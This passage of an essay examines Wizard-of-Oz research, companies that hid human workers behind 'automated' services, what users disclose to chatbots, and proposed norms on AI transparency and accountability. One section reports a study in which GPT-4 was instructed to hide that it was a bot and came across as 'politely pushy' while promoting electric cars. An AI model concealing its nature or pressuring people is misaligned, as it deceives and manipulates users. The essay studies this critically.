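Nasir, Oppliger and colleagues (2022), in *Questioning Wizard of Oz*, tested whether researchers need to hide the wizard. They had 29 adults play Connect 4 against a computer, with a humanoid robot teammate suggesting moves. A person in a booth behind the participant operated the robot in every session. At the start, the robot told 11 participants, "I am being controlled by a human", told nine that it was fully autonomous, and told the other nine nothing about who controlled it.

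After the game, the robot asked participants to prove that they were human. Those who had heard that it was autonomous made more effort to explain than those who had heard about the operator (p = 0.04). The groups didn't differ significantly in how likeable, intelligent or trustworthy they found the robot.

The manipulation check suggests that people hardly took the robot at its word.

| What the robot said | Thought it was autonomous | Unsure | Thought a human controlled it |
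|---|---|---|---|
| It was autonomous | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| A human controlled it | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Nothing | 5 | 2 | 2 |

Half of the people who heard each statement believed the opposite, excluding those who were unsure. That makes m and h both 0.5, so the formula predicts no difference between the two groups. However, they answered the question about being human differently.

The robot's words may have influenced people who didn't believe them, as Laban suggested about the chatbot Sam. People may also have changed their minds before they filled in the questionnaire, as Nasir and colleagues acknowledge. But the difference could easily be due to chance, since they ran many tests on groups of about ten. They also report two differences in how often people followed the robot's advice, both with p = 0.05, but recalculating from their test statistics gives 0.053 and 0.055, just above the usual threshold.

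Nasir and colleagues suggest that researchers may not need to hide the wizard in some settings, but their results support this only weakly. They told 11 people about the wizard, and groups of that size can reliably reveal only differences of about d = 1.3 or larger. Just three of the 11 believed what they were told. That account was also only partly true, since a game-solving program chose the moves and the wizard passed them on.

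Telling people that a person controlled the robot can change how they judge it, if they believe what they are told. Nasir and colleagues describe an earlier study in which children rated a robot as less intelligent after learning that a person had operated it. To find out what happens when adults know from the start, researchers could introduce them to the wizard.

### What the wizard adds to the results

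Even when all participants believe the cover story, the wizard may treat them differently from one another. Readers can seldom check this from published reports. Of the 54 robot experiments that Riek reviewed, hardly any measured the wizard's errors, and only about three reported training the wizard beforehand. She proposed reporting guidelines in response.

*Eye-tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (2025) follows the reporting guidelines for Wizard-of-Oz studies. It states that the experimenter acted as the wizard and that one session had to be restarted. But its entry under "wizard error" records a robot malfunction, so it doesn't show how often the experimenter made mistakes in controlling the robot.

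Wizards have many chances to make mistakes. Labat's eight wizards had one hour of training and then handled 2,148 conversations, nearly 270 each. They wrote their own replies and had to label the strategy behind each message before sending it, which probably added to the delays participants noticed. A tired wizard may also become slower or curter. If one condition tends to come later in the day, fatigue can look like an effect of that condition.

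A written protocol helps, but it can't cover everything. Porcheron and colleagues' protocol for their voice-controlled vacuum cleaner included instructions for what the wizard should do if a participant interrupted the robot. But the study was about what people would say to the robot, so the wizard still had to improvise.

A wizard who knows the hypothesis may also bias the results without meaning to, for example by giving people a little more time to speak when they are expected to open up to a machine. Labat's wizards knew whether they were supposed to leave each customer pleased, neutral or annoyed. This was reasonable because the researchers wanted examples of all three, but the same kind of knowledge would spoil a comparison of frames. In Nasir's experiment, the wizard operated the robot that announced the frame, and so almost certainly knew which frame was in use.

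Some roles are also unpleasant. In the Robovie experiment, a hidden researcher had to cheat 40 students out of a prize and then argue with them about it. *Wizard of Awwws* examines the psychological effects of such work on researchers, whom ethics reviews generally overlook. A wizard who feels guilty may also give in sooner, which would affect the results.

### The same wizard at different controls

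In *Users and Wizards in Conversations*, Miniota, Torubarova and Pereira (2026) tested how much the wizard's equipment matters. Twenty-five people each had three five-minute conversations about ethical dilemmas with a robotic head. Five novice wizards, all with experience in the performing arts, controlled it through three interfaces. The first showed the wizard video and an automatic transcript of the participant's speech, and the second added live sound. With both, the wizard mostly pressed buttons to make a synthetic voice speak prepared lines. The third, a virtual-reality headset, relayed the wizard's own voice and facial expressions.

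The interruption rates for live sound and the headset in this table come from the published statistical model.

| | Transcript | Live sound | Headset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap before the robot replied | 6.7 s | 2.7 s | 2.3 s |
| Changes of speaker where the robot interrupted | 18% | 14% | 6% |
| Time the participant spoke | 93 s | 106 s | 123 s |
| Likeability, out of 5 | 2.88 | 3.55 | 4.04 |

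The headset changed the voice, the face and the choice of words at once, so it is hard to know which change people liked. The comparison between the transcript and live sound is easier to interpret, because only what the wizard could hear changed. Switching to live sound cut the robot's delay by four seconds, and participants talked more and liked the robot better.

Participants spoke about a third longer with the headset than with the transcript. In Laban's third experiment, people spoke only about a fifth longer to a person than to a robot. The tasks differed, but a researcher who measures disclosure by speaking time could mistake the effect of better equipment for greater trust in the partner.

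The transcript makes the wizard more like a real program, because a wizard who reads a speech recogniser's mistakes understands less than one who hears every word. But the wizards found the transcript frustrating, and a pause of nearly seven seconds is very long compared with ordinary conversation, where people typically reply within about a fifth of a second.

The headset had the opposite problem. When the researchers asked whether a human might be controlling any of the systems, 42 percent of participants picked the headset version, and over half of those mentioned the voice. The question invited suspicion, but a human voice is also a strong clue. Miniota and colleagues recommend such interfaces because future robots will respond more smoothly. That is a good reason to use them to study conversation, but not to study how people behave when they believe they are talking to a machine.

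The wizards rated the headset the most demanding to use, and one found it harder with reluctant or defensive participants, because building rapport was then largely up to the wizard. The simulated machine may therefore behave differently with shy participants than with talkative ones.

*Autonomy in socially assistive robotics* (2025) reports that some researchers object that an experiment with a wizard is really contact between two people through a robot. This objection is weak against experiments that isolate the effect of belief, because they deliberately give everyone the same human operator. It is much stronger against predictions about how people would treat a working robot. A wizard can understand hints and half-finished sentences that no program of the 1990s could have, so people had less reason to get frustrated with the simulation than they would have had with the product.

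### Small groups of students

Small samples can exaggerate effects as well as miss them. Aharoni and Fridlund had 20 students in each group, so a difference would be statistically significant only if d was at least 0.64. If the true effect is 0.3, any significant result in the right direction must be more than twice the true size. Their result for smiling, 0.69, is just above that threshold. Disbelief reduces effects, while the habit of publishing significant results inflates the reported ones, and a single small study can't show which has mattered more.

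The participants are also unusually alike. Elson's participants were 19 to 24 years old. In Labat's study, more than 83 percent were aged 18 to 26, and three-quarters were women. Nasir's were students and staff of one Swiss university. Students may be more alert to deception in experiments, and some of Labat's participants said the nature of the study had made them suspicious. Students also have less experience of illness, debt and other matters people might hesitate to disclose than older patients do.

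### When "computer" means something else

Participants' expectations of machines can date from years before a paper's publication. Ferland and colleagues published in 2026 but collected their conversations between February 2019 and May 2020. Labat's data also predate the release of ChatGPT. Some of her participants recognised a human by humour, empathy or a feel for context, which people now also find in chatbots. Fewer participants would probably identify a wizard from those clues today, though they might still notice spelling mistakes and slow typing.

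It has probably become harder to persuade people that a partner is human. More than two-thirds of Elson's students rejected that story even before fluent chatbots were common. In terms of the formula, m may be falling while h rises. If m drops from 0.3 to 0.1 but h climbs from 0.1 to 0.4, the observed difference shrinks from 0.6 to 0.5 times the true one. (These shares are invented.)

People now expect much more of a computer than they did in 1984, so a new experiment that repeats the old instructions word for word would not repeat the old treatment. Researchers can reduce the problem by telling participants what the machine can do, as Branigan's team did when it presented one computer as more capable than another.

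### Language models as wizards

A language model can now do much of what the wizard did. In *On LLM Wizards*, Fang, Bravo and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 in this role, though newer models have long since surpassed it. They first had it hold 131 conversations with simulated participants, also GPT-4, to check for offensive or confusing messages before exposing people to them. In some conversations it chatted casually, and in others it tried to persuade its partner to buy an electric car, switch to green household appliances or give to charity. The researchers found almost nothing toxic, but the model repeated itself more as the conversations went on.

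Fifty-six people then chatted with "Jamie", the same model instructed to promote electric cars and hide that it was a bot. They rated the conversations highly, at about 4.4 out of 5, and found the content natural, but many recognised that Jamie was a bot because it typed too fast. Two experts who read a sample of the transcripts found Jamie "politely pushy" with people who didn't want an electric car. It also assumed that people could charge a car at home, and showed little sympathy when they said they couldn't afford one.

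The model repeated itself less with real people than with simulated ones, and its pushiness became evident only with real people. Simulated participants are therefore useful for catching dangerous messages, but they are a poor guide to how a conversation with a person will go.

A robot run by a language model can respond too slowly. In *Gaze-supported Large Language Model Framework for Bi-directional Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), participants found the model's instructions clear but complained of long delays and some inappropriate answers. One wondered whether the robot had been slow "or maybe it was my fault", as Kelley's volunteers had blamed their own typing. Usability ratings did not differ significantly from those for a scripted robot.

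Many researchers combine a model with a human. According to *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), an experimenter may approve each reply before the robot speaks it, or step in when the conversation breaks down. This protects participants, but it means that a program and a person share control of the robot. Unless a study reports how often the human intervened, readers can't tell whose performance it measured.

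A model doesn't get tired, and the researcher can withhold from it which frame a participant has heard. But its wording varies from one run to the next, and a participant who mentions the frame can still change how it replies. A company may also alter or withdraw a model, which makes the experiment hard to repeat.

Replacing the human wizard with a program also changes which participants researchers deceive. Researchers who use a human wizard deceive the participants who are told their partner is a machine, while researchers who have a program answer everyone deceive only those who are told their partner is human.

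## Commercial services with hidden workers, and what people tell assistants now

Like researchers running Wizard-of-Oz experiments, some companies have offered paying customers a service that seemed automatic while hidden workers did the job or listened to the recordings. Nobody checked what these customers believed or debriefed them, so they learned the truth from journalists or prosecutors, if at all. But they had real errands and secrets, which laboratory participants often lack.

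### Workers who did the machine's job

Presto Automation, a Californian company, sold restaurants a system called Presto Voice that took spoken orders at the drive-thru. In five filings between October 2022 and May 2023, the company claimed that the system eliminated human order taking. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what listed companies tell investors, found that this was false.

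According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), the first version of Presto's own software turned the driver's speech into text. A worker, usually in the Philippines or India, read the text and entered every order, which the system then confirmed aloud. A newer version, which Presto began testing in June 2023, still needed a worker about 70 percent of the time.

At Presto, software recognised the words and a person worked out what the customer wanted. Presto's workers had to cope with the software's mistakes, as Miniota's wizards did when they had only a transcript. The Dundee dictation experiments used the reverse arrangement, with a hidden person recognising the words and a computer spelling them.

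Presto also told investors that more than 95 percent of orders needed no intervention, but this counted only intervention by restaurant staff, not by the workers abroad. In January 2023 an executive objected internally that the company wasn't disclosing that "AI is doing NONE of the work". By December 2023, Presto was acknowledging that off-site agents helped with more than 70 percent of interactions, according to The Star's *AI-powered drive-thru is actually run almost entirely by humans* (2023). Presto settled the SEC's case in January 2025 without admitting or denying the findings.

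The allegations about Nate, a shopping app, have not yet been tested in court. Nate promised one-tap purchases on any shopping website. In *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* (2025), the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, alleges that Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, told investors the app worked "without human intervention" when its automation rate was effectively zero. Hundreds of contractors at a call centre in the Philippines allegedly completed the purchases by hand. According to the indictment as quoted by PhilSTAR Life, Saniger had an employee set up a second call centre in Romania when a natural disaster in the Philippines caused a backlog in October 2021.

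Saniger raised more than $40 million. He pleaded not guilty to fraud in December 2025 (MLex, *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges*, 2025). *Evolution of AI washing enforcement*, by the law firm White & Case, contrasts the criminal charges with a similar matter, apparently Presto's, that the SEC had settled a few months earlier without a fine.

Both cases concern deceived investors, and neither establishes what customers believed. A driver ordering a burger may never have wondered who was typing in the order. Nate's customers had more at stake, because the app was supposed to enter their billing and delivery details. If the allegations are true, a stranger in a call centre presumably handled those details instead. Some customers would have objected to that, though others might not have cared as long as their orders arrived.

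Hidden workers also make it harder to assign blame. A driver who got the wrong burger would probably have blamed the software, even if a worker had misread the screen.

### A companion who may or may not have seemed artificial

Customers have more to reveal when the service is companionship. In *The Quiet Cost of Emotional Labor*, Michael Geoffrey Asia (2025) describes his work in Nairobi as a "chat moderator", writing romantic and sexual messages under invented identities. He ran three to five personas at a time and was paid $0.05 a message. Several workers could share a persona across shifts, so he had to read the earlier messages before continuing another worker's conversation. Users confided in him about marriages, divorces and the fear of dying alone.

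Asia suspected that some users thought he was an AI, because they asked whether he was real or tested him with questions. But people who expect a human and worry about bots do the same. The company never clarified what users had been told, and he never found out. His account therefore shows that people confided in a hidden worker, but not that they thought he was a machine.

Asia's account is more informative about the wizard's experience. *Wizard of Awwws* had raised concerns about the psychological effects of deceiving participants for a few sessions. Asia deceived people for a living, under an agreement that forbade him to tell even his wife, and says guilt kept him awake. When the platform once asked him to prove he wasn't a bot, he insisted that he was a real woman. This is one man's testimony, though he also interviewed seven colleagues, who gave their own accounts.

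### People who listened afterwards

Apple's voice assistant, Siri, answered by itself, but contractors later listened to some of the recordings to check its responses. The Guardian reported in 2019 that they regularly heard confidential medical information, drug deals and couples having sex. Apple's consumer privacy documents did not explicitly mention these contractors.

Apple suspended the reviews and apologised. In *Improving Siri's privacy protections* (2019), it said that reviewers had handled less than 0.2 percent of requests. For someone who made ten requests a day, up to seven of the year's 3,650 could reach a reviewer if Apple picked them at random. Apple promised to let only its own employees listen, and only to recordings from users who opted in. Apple resumed the reviews that October with an update that showed users a notice, according to Inquirer Technology's *Apple resumes human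 reviews of Siri audio with iPhone update* (2019).

Users sued Apple, claiming that Siri had recorded them without being asked to and that they hadn't known humans were listening. A judge approved a $95 million settlement (Courthouse News, *Judge approves $95 million Apple settlement over Siri privacy case*, 2025). Apple denied wrongdoing and told Axios (2025) that it had settled to avoid more litigation. In January 2026 Google agreed to pay $68 million over similar claims about its assistant, also denying wrongdoing (Insurance Journal, *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million*, 2026). The proposed deal covers people whose recordings went to an outside review company (Bloomberg Law, *Google Agrees to Pay $68 Million Over Device Recordings Suit*, 2026).

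The most shocking Siri recordings, such as those of couples having sex, are poor evidence about self-disclosure because the people in them were presumably not confiding in Siri. Users could wake Siri by accident, and one of the reviewers' tasks was to judge whether this had happened.

Typed chats are better evidence, because people have to write and send them. Smith (2025), in *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information*, describes Business Insider's interviews with four contractors who reviewed conversations with Meta's chatbot. The contractors said users gave it their names, phone numbers and email addresses, talked to it as they might to a friend or romantic partner, and sent it selfies and explicit photos. One worker estimated that nearly 70 percent of the chats they reviewed contained identifying information, according to The Hans India's *Meta Contractors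 Accessed Private AI Chats Containing Personal Data*. That figure is one person's impression, and the chats that worker saw may not resemble Meta's chats in general.

Meta replied that it limits what contractors see, and that its published policies allow contractors working on personalisation to see some personal information. Its users were right that a program was answering them, but many may not have realised that a person could read the conversation afterwards.

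In February 2026 two Swedish newspapers reported that workers at Sama, an outsourcing company in Kenya, had reviewed footage of people undressing and using the toilet, taken from Meta's smart glasses. Fortune (2026) quoted one worker as saying, "I don't think they know, because if they knew they wouldn't be recording." Meta then ended its contract with Sama, and 1,108 workers received six days' notice, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people*.

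A lawsuit alleges that Meta misled buyers by marketing the glasses as "designed for privacy, controlled by you". Hong (2026) reports in *Feeding the beast* that the plaintiffs expanded the suit in August to include bystanders the glasses had recorded. Meta disputes the allegations, and the plaintiffs have not proved them in court.

The experiment with Ellie had no group who knew that a program was talking to them while a person only watched. Siri's and Meta's users were in roughly that position, except that many of them didn't know about the person. If people open up because they think nobody is listening, they should become more guarded once they learn that somebody is. Comparing what people asked Siri before and after Apple's notice could test this, although the scandal may also have driven away the users who cared most about privacy.

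### What people type to chatbots

Three analyses measured how often people reveal personal information to ChatGPT. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) searched conversations for health information. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) and *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) searched users' complete donated histories for many kinds of personal information. In the table, a turn is one user message and the reply.

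| Conversations analysed | What counted | How often |
|---|---|---|
| 179,057 conversations | Explicit personal health information | 21% of conversations |
| 1.24 million messages from users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan | Personal information | 34.5% of messages |
| 138,000 conversations from 300 users in the US and Europe | Personal data | 35% of conversations, 22% of turns |

Software did the labelling in all three, and the percentages aren't directly comparable. A conversation with twenty messages counts even if it contains only one personal detail.

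Much of the information was fairly harmless. About two-thirds of the conversations with health information were low-risk, involving such things as general lifestyle tracking. Those that posed a high or extreme privacy risk made up less than 4 percent of all conversations. (The published counts of conversations with and without health information add up to 337 more than the total, which is too few to matter.)

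Karnam and colleagues found personal data in more than half of the conversations about mental health. This fits Weisband and Kiesler's finding that computers increased disclosure most when questions were sensitive, but it is also hard to ask anyone for help with depression without revealing something personal. The logs don't include a comparison group who took the same problem to a human, so we can't tell from them whether people told ChatGPT more than they would have told a friend or a doctor.

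Disclosure also became more common and more varied over the three years that Karnam's data cover. This resembles the experiment in which people told a robot more over five weeks, except that the machine in Karnam's logs changed over time. People talked about health and mental health more often with GPT-4o than with the older GPT-3.5, so they may have revealed more because they had found new uses for a better program, rather than because they felt closer to it.

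Zaman and Garimella report that half of users had revealed something personal within the first 14 percent of their messages. For someone who has sent 500 messages, that means by the seventieth. If personal details were spread evenly through everyone's messages, the first would typically appear by about the third message (1 / 0.345 = 2.9). So either some people disclose far more than others, as Joanna's users did, or many people take a while to open up.

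People who avoid sharing personal details may still give some away. Zaman and Garimella removed messages in which users explicitly described themselves and asked a language model to guess the users' characteristics from the rest. Its guesses scored 0.86 for country and 0.76 for gender on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong guesses and missed cases. But the model relied heavily on stereotypes and mistook half of the women for men. Revealing information in this way isn't self-disclosure, because the users didn't volunteer it.

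### Who agrees to share a chat history

Both groups of donors were paid volunteers from online work platforms. Karnam and colleagues paid $5 for a history of conversations and accepted only people with at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days. Someone whose history included an affair or a crime might well turn down $5, so the donations probably miss some of the most sensitive conversations. But heavy users may confide more than occasional ones, which would raise the estimate.

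The donors at least typed their messages without expecting researchers to read them. They can therefore be compared with users of WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, who knew in advance that the service would share what they wrote. Karnam and colleagues picked 300 WildChat users who met the same minimum activity requirement.

| Average | WildChat users | Donors |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations per user | 418 | 461 |
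| Turns per conversation | 2.6 | 6.0 |
| Length of a conversation, from first message to last | 0.4 hours | 16.6 hours |

Karnam and colleagues argue that people may behave differently when they know that others will see their conversations. The shorter conversations fit that argument and the finding that people were more guarded with Ellie when they thought someone was watching. But these users chose their own service, and a person who wants a long, private talk is unlikely to choose one that shares its conversations. The number of turns also doesn't show how much anyone disclosed.

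### Who people think can read their chats

People who confide in chatbots don't necessarily think their conversations are private. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), more than 80 percent of survey respondents rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. Respondents considered these conversations more sensitive than emails but less so than text messages and phone calls. On average, they disagreed that their conversations would stay private.

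People disclose anyway partly because they want a useful answer. Students in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) tended to share sensitive details if they thought the chatbot needed them. One student was glad that leaving details out hadn't affected a reply, because they "would not want [the chatbot] to lose accuracy" for the sake of privacy. Only a handful of students took part, but the study supports the idea that expected usefulness can outweigh worries about privacy.

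People are also often wrong about where the risk lies. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), one student feared that another user could extract their secrets by asking ChatGPT the right questions, and a second student worried about a stolen password. *Beyond PII* (2025) describes a survey in which people made little use of chatbots' privacy controls, and many misunderstood what deleting their data or opting out of its use for training would do.

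Correcting these mistakes might not change much. *PrivacySIM* (2026) summarises a survey about chatbots in group chats on services such as WhatsApp. Many people underestimated how much these bots could see, including deleted messages. But even people who knew a lot about this usually kept using the bots because they were useful.

This seems to conflict with the experiment on Ellie, in which telling people about an observer made them more fearful. But those participants thought a particular person was watching them at that moment. A chatbot user who vaguely knows that a company stores conversations has no particular person in mind, and may reasonably think nobody will ever read theirs.

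Any one conversation may stay private, but stored conversations can spread widely. Zaman and Garimella note that companies keep chat logs under court orders and prepare them for advertising, and that researchers release some as public datasets. One such dataset, WildChat, contains conversations from more than 2.6 million users.

### Giving an assistant the keys

In 2026 people could also start using personal agents, assistants that act through a user's email and payment accounts. Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said more than 10 million people had used the company's agent, Muse, according to a Fortune headline. An agent that can shop by itself would do what Nate allegedly only pretended its app could do.

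An agent with access to an inbox can read years of messages without its user confiding anything in conversation. Counting words or personal remarks, as researchers did with Laban's robot and Joanna, would miss nearly all of this information. The messages also contain the secrets of the friends and relatives who wrote them and who, like the bystanders in the lawsuit over Meta's glasses, never agreed to share them with a machine.

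Connecting a payment account to an agent is stronger evidence of trust than an answer on a questionnaire, because the agent's mistakes could cost the user money. But the number of people who have tried an agent doesn't show how many connected their email or bank card, or how many check each purchase before it goes through. Someone who approves every payment relies on the agent much less than someone who lets it spend freely.

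### Following a chatbot's suggestions

There is less field evidence on reliance than on disclosure. Karnam and colleagues measured how often people followed ChatGPT's suggestions about where to take the conversation next. The share of conversations in which people followed at least one suggestion rose from about 11 percent to almost 50 percent over the period studied.

People didn't necessarily become more compliant. If a program makes more suggestions, people will follow at least one in more conversations even if they are no more willing to accept each one. Over the whole period, ChatGPT made a suggestion in 42.9 percent of turns and users followed it in 18.3 percent of turns, so they accepted about 43 percent of suggestions.

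In an invented example, people always accept 40 percent of suggestions, and each decision is independent. With k suggestions in a conversation, the chance of following at least one is

1 − 0.6ᵏ

This is 40 percent for one suggestion and 78 percent for three. To separate willingness from opportunity, researchers would need to track the share of suggestions people accepted in each period.

Following a suggestion also differs from relying on advice, since someone who accepts an offer to turn a list into a table risks very little. Of Karnam's participants, 45 percent named medical advice as one of their main uses of ChatGPT, but the study didn't measure how often the advice was wrong or how often people acted on wrong advice.

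To show over-trust, researchers would also need to know what people had reason to believe, as with the robot in the smoke. A user who has caught a chatbot inventing facts has less reason to trust its next answer than one who has only seen it be right. A chat log may include the earlier mistake, but it ends when the user stops typing, so researchers can't tell from it whether someone who asked about chest pain then called a doctor.

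## What the findings imply for how assistants should behave

An experiment can show that people admit more when they think nobody is listening, but concluding that a company should tell them when somebody is also requires a moral premise, such as that people should decide who hears their secrets. The evidence on perceived machines bears on four proposed norms for assistants, some of which depend on such a premise much more than others.

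### Saying who or what is answering

Assistants shouldn't pass as humans, or humans as assistants, because people treat the same partner differently depending on what they think it is. The students in Shechtman and Horowitz's study, for example, were far more sociable with a program when they thought it was human. People can also fail to notice that a label is false, as the volunteers in Kelley's study did. A false label can therefore lead people to reveal things they would otherwise have kept private, or to accept comfort they would otherwise have doubted.

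Honesty has a drawback, though, because people feel less heard and less close to their partner when they know that an AI wrote the messages. If a lonely person feels better believing that a human wrote the message, correcting them may seem unkind.

One reply is that they may find out anyway. Suppose a false label adds g points of closeness while the person believes it, but leaves them l points worse off than an honest label would if they discover the truth. If the probability of discovery is q, then

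average effect of the false label = (1 − q)g − ql

This is positive only if l is less than g(1 − q)/q. In the survival experiment by Elson's team, 34 of 48 students realised that their supposedly human partner was a chatbot, so q was about 0.71. If g is 0.45 points on a nine-point scale, the amount by which the AI label lowered scores in Kleinert's study, the false label does more harm than good when discovery causes a loss of more than about 0.19 points. But Elson's chatbot was clumsy, and the argument from discovery gets weaker as programs improve. If only one person in ten recognises a better program as a chatbot, the threshold rises to about 4 points, and the false label will usually do more good than harm.

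An argument based on choice doesn't have this weakness. In Wenger's experiments, people who knew which responses came from a human and which from an AI chose the human's more often, although they rated the AI's higher. They evidently wanted something besides a well-written response, and a false label would have overridden that preference without their knowing. The argument assumes that people are entitled to choose whom they confide in, even if the choice leaves them feeling slightly worse, so someone who cares only about how people feel can reject it.

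People can be more candid when they believe they are talking to a machine, so a hidden human operator might help a patient who would otherwise keep quiet. But a clinic can get the same candour without deceiving patients by letting a program run the interview with no person involved. With Ellie in 2014, that meant accepting clumsier replies, whereas current assistants can hold a fluent conversation without a hidden operator. A service that still needs people, as Presto's drive-thru did, can tell customers that a person may step in.

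The norm clearly forbids a false claim to be human, but the experiments don't show how far an honest label can offset simulated feeling. Rosén, Billing and colleagues argue in *Ethical Challenges in the Human-Robot Interaction Field* (2021) that a robot that displays emotions may deceive people who don't know what it can really do. They also object to the term "care robot" because it may lead people to expect a machine that cares. They describe an experiment in which changing only the picture of a robot on a questionnaire's cover changed people's answers about robots. If a picture can do that, a notice at the top of a chat may not cancel the effect of an assistant saying in a warm voice that it is worried about the user.

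### Knowing who can read the conversation

People were more guarded with Ellie when they thought a person was watching. If people open up partly because they believe nobody is listening, then a company whose contractors read chats without users' knowledge is collecting some disclosures that users would otherwise have withheld. Users should therefore know who can read what they say, including anyone who reads it days later.

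A company could object that if a notice works, it may stop someone from mentioning drug use or suicidal thoughts, or lead users to refuse reviews that would have caught dangerous answers. If it doesn't work, as the survey of chatbots in group chats suggests, there is little point in giving it.

But both halves of this objection concern the average user. A notice that most people ignore can still matter a great deal to a soldier who fears losing a security clearance. The company can also make the notice less frightening by giving fewer people access, as Apple promised to do with Siri recordings.

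The wording of the notice matters too. "We may use your conversations to improve our services" leaves users to guess whether a person will read them. A more useful notice would state whether employees or contractors read chats, whether those readers see names, and how users can refuse. Researchers could test such notices by giving everyone the same program and varying the stated chance that a person will later read the transcript. That would show whether even a one-in-a-thousand chance makes people hold back.

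The evidence supports the claim that an audience changes what people say, but it doesn't show that being read by a stranger harms them. For example, a contractor in another country who reads an anonymous message about an affair may never affect the writer's life. Anyone who thinks the writer has still been wronged is assuming that people should control who learns their secrets.

Informing people can also conflict with protecting them. California's new law on children and companion chatbots, as given in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires operators to act when a child seems to be at credible and imminent risk of self-harm. They must either notify a parent, if the accounts are linked and this wouldn't put the child in serious danger, or give the child a direct route to a crisis line. They must also tell children with linked accounts that a parent may be notified.

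A teenager who reads that warning may say less, and the chatbot may then miss the danger. Reporting to parents secretly would avoid this only until a teenager found out and told others. Operators can use the crisis line to help without involving a parent. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) describes the alert to parents as compulsory, but the law lets operators choose.

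### Signalling limits when mistakes are costly

Two volunteers followed the emergency robot's directions into a dark room where they could see no exit. People evidently don't always take a machine's limits into account without being prompted, so an assistant should make its limits clear when following its advice is risky.

Capable assistants are often right, however, so a warning that makes people ignore good advice also does harm. In an invented example, people ask an assistant 1,000 questions. It correctly answers 95 percent of the 900 ordinary ones and 40 percent of the 100 unusual ones. People working alone correctly answer 70 percent of each kind.

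| What people do | Right answers out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Always follow the assistant | 895 |
| Never follow it | 700 |
| See a warning on every answer and ignore half of them at random | about 798 |
| See a warning only on unusual questions and ignore those answers | 925 |

The general warning reduces the number of right answers by nearly 100, while the selective one increases it by 30. But the selective warning helps only if the assistant can tell which questions are unusual. Each warning on an ordinary question lowers the expected number of right answers by 0.25 (0.95 − 0.70), so 120 such warnings would cancel the gain.

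This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. When they aren't, an assistant that is nearly always right may still need to stop and ask. Let a be the probability that it is right, H the harm done by a mistake, and c the cost of checking. If a check always catches the mistake, it is worth making when

(1 − a)H > c

Suppose an agent is right 99 percent of the time about which files to delete, a wrong deletion destroys five hours' work, and asking first takes a minute. Deleting without asking loses an average of three minutes' work (1 percent of 300 minutes), so the agent should ask. If it is equally reliable at choosing a synonym, which takes seconds to change back, it should choose one without asking.

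Telling people they are dealing with an AI is no substitute for this. The European Commission's Q&A page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, suggests that notice will help people "calibrate their trust in the content". But the notice is the same on good answers and bad ones. In the medical-advice experiment, people rated advice as less reliable when it carried an AI label. That improves their judgement only if they would otherwise have trusted the advice too much.

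Explanations have a similar problem. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues found that people were more likely to follow a robot against the crowd if it explained itself, which helps only when the robot is right. None of the robot experiments tested a plain admission of limits. Researchers could test one by having an evacuation robot announce that its map is out of date and seeing who still follows it.

This norm depends less than the others on an assumption about consent. Someone who cares only about results could accept it, as long as the warnings appear in the right places.

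### A person or company that answers for errors

Most of the students cheated by Robovie's false count held the robot morally accountable to some degree, although the researchers had planned the miscount. People can therefore blame a machine when the people responsible are out of sight, and it would be unwise to let that blame determine who pays. A named person or company should answer for an assistant's errors, so that anyone harmed by them knows whom to contact.

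A company can be required to answer for an assistant's error without being liable for all the damage. It would be unfair to make it pay for every loss that involves its product, and developers may object that they can't foresee everything an assistant will do, or that a user's reckless instruction may have caused the damage. The company can still explain what happened, correct the fault and argue about its share.

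California law makes this distinction. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still present other defences, including evidence about causation and foreseeability. The law firm Baker Botts says the rule dates from January 1, 2026, and shifts accountability to the people and organisations behind a system.

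If a robot like Robovie had miscounted by itself, its maker couldn't have avoided a claim by arguing that the robot acted independently. The maker could still have argued that the student mumbled. The rule covers users as well as developers, so a restaurant that runs an ordering system can't blame the software's independence either. But the rule doesn't require anyone to state on the product in advance who is responsible, so a customer may still have to work out whether to approach the restaurant, the company that sold the system or the developer of the underlying model.

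The experiments give this norm only indirect support, because they don't show that people who blame a robot blame its makers less. The stronger arguments, which hold whether or not people blame machines, are that a machine has no money to pay compensation and that a company can change its product.

### What researchers owe the people they deceive

The first norm, applied strictly, would forbid every Wizard-of-Oz experiment, because each one presents a human as a machine. Researchers who think the knowledge justifies the deception accept duties in return.

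A university ethics board approved Ferland and colleagues' study, including the deception. Participants consented in writing beforehand, including to the publication of anonymised transcripts. They earned course credit, but none of the researchers was involved in the courses, which should have made it easier to refuse. After revealing the hidden operator at the end of the fourth session, the researchers let participants change or withdraw their consent, though this didn't quite amount to a promise to delete their data. Decades earlier, Dahlbäck and colleagues went further and offered to destroy the dialogue.

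These safeguards are not universal. According to Rosén and colleagues, the field had no standard practice for the ethics of such experiments in 2021, and robot researchers tended to underreport how they handled ethical questions. Rosén and colleagues call for attention to ethics approval, consent, privacy and debriefing. They also want participants to understand what the robot can do, since someone who leaves with an inflated idea of robots may lose trust in them later. A good debriefing therefore has to explain the robot's real abilities as well as reveal that a person was controlling it.

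After debriefing, a participant who told Joanna about a family quarrel can keep the transcript out of a publication, but can't make the operator forget it. An ethics board therefore needs to consider in advance what people are likely to reveal. Researchers could also ask participants beforehand to accept some unspecified deception. That would respect their choice better, but it would probably make more of them suspicious, and disbelief shrinks the effects researchers are trying to measure.

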